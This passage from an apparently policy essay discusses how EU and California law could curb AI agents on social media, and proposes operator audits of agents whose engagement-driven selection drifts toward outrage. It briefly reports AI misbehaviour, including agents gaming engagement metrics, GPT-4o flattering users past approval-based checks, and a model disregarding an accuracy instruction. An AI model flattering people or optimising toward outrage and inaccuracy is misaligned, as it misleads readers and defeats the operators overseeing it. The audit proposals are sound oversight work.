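The EU's Digital Services Act goes beyond disclosure. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to elections and public debate. The measures the law lists include marking deepfakes prominently. A platform that found its metrics were pushing agents toward outrage could, for example, cap tests or change its ranking. The law could therefore act on any factor in the drift, but its effect depends on what platforms admit in their risk assessments and which remedies regulators accept.

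American rules vary by state, and California's are among the most developed. Its bot law has applied since July 2019. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) summarises the law as forbidding people to use an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote. An agent that posts outrage to gain followers might not be trying to do either of these things. The AB 410 bill would have widened the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

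California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amendment, AB 853, applies from 1 January 2027, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. According to Crowell's *California’s AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May Be Amended* (2025), the amendment requires social media platforms with at least two million monthly users to preserve and disclose data. This could help readers and researchers recognise AI content, but it doesn't change how that content is rewarded.

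State laws on feeds mostly protect children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict algorithmic feeds for minors whose parents haven't consented. California will also require platforms to show young users large warning labels from January 2027, according to Pillsbury's *California AI Law Table*. These laws would hardly change the metrics of an agent whose followers are adults.

### Anonymity, speech and enforcement

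Identity rules could endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident who uses an agent to publish news about a government could go to prison if the agent had to name its owner. A platform could keep the owner's identity private and show readers only that the agent has a verified owner. This would help unless someone hacked the platform or a court ordered it to hand over the records. Limiting the rule to automated accounts would protect most people, but those whom a detector mistakes for bots might have to identify themselves to prove they are human.

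Labels raise a free speech objection because they force speakers to say something that may drive readers away. Someone who uses AI to write in a second language could lose readers just as a spam network would. The EU's exemption for reviewed text protects that person if they can arrange a proper review. A California Assembly analysis presents the argument for AB 410, which is that the bill "does not ban bots" and only requires them to disclose what they are.

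A cap on how many experiments people run on their readers seems easier to defend on these grounds than a cap on posts, because they could still publish as much as they liked.

Enforcement is the most serious problem for labels, since operators who deceive people are the least likely to use them. If only honest agents carry labels, readers may trust the dishonest ones more. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which should worry companies with European customers but not anonymous spammers who can't be found.

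Machine-readable marks can help if AI companies apply them by default. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its model Claude. But an operator could rewrite the text with a downloaded model that adds no marks. A mark also doesn't show whether an agent acted alone or a person asked for help with one paragraph.

X has removed more than 40,000 automated accounts in a single month, according to Digiday. Nobody outside the company knows how many it missed or how many of the operators came back.

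### What operators could be made to do

An agent's operator can see drafts and instructions that a platform can't, and so is best placed to notice drift. Article 50 doesn't require operators to look for it. A useful rule would require them to compare the level of outrage in the agent's posts with its starting level at regular intervals.

An auditor needs about 160 posts from before and 160 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in outrage of 0.31 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise of 0.15, the effect of one round in the earlier example, takes about 700 posts from each period. An agent that posts every hour produces 700 posts in a month, but one that posts daily takes almost two years. If the outrage detector has a correlation of only 0.5 with true outrage, the auditor needs four times as many posts in each case.

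Auditing the drafts as well would speed this up, since there are more of them. It would also help explain why the published posts are angry. If the average draft is no angrier than before, the agent is just choosing its angriest drafts to publish, and the operator can fix that by changing how it chooses. If the average draft has become angrier, the operator may need to clear the agent's memory or restore an earlier model.

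The news may also have become more upsetting since the first sample. The operator could allow for this by keeping a frozen copy of the original agent, giving it and the current agent the same news each day, and comparing their drafts. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with human creators.

The audit should use measures that the agent is not learning to satisfy. User approval, for example, was a poor test for flattery in GPT-4o.

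Rules could also require operators to include accuracy in what the agent tries to maximise, so that a draft's accuracy affects whether it is selected. An instruction to be accurate may not be enough, as it wasn't for one of El and Zou's models.

An operator could subtract a penalty from a draft's score for each unsupported claim, or reject any draft that contains one. Rejection is safer when engagement is heavy-tailed. If the penalty is two standard deviations of engagement but an unsupported claim would make the draft go viral and gain five, the draft still scores higher with the claim than without it. Rejection also need not reduce popularity much, judging by the earlier calculation from El and Zou's results.

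A furious post can be accurate, so operators would need a separate penalty for outrage. Many would have little reason to adopt one if angry posts made them money. A platform could give them a reason by making regular audits a condition of automated posting. It already has the published posts and the reaction counts, so it could check part of what an operator reported.
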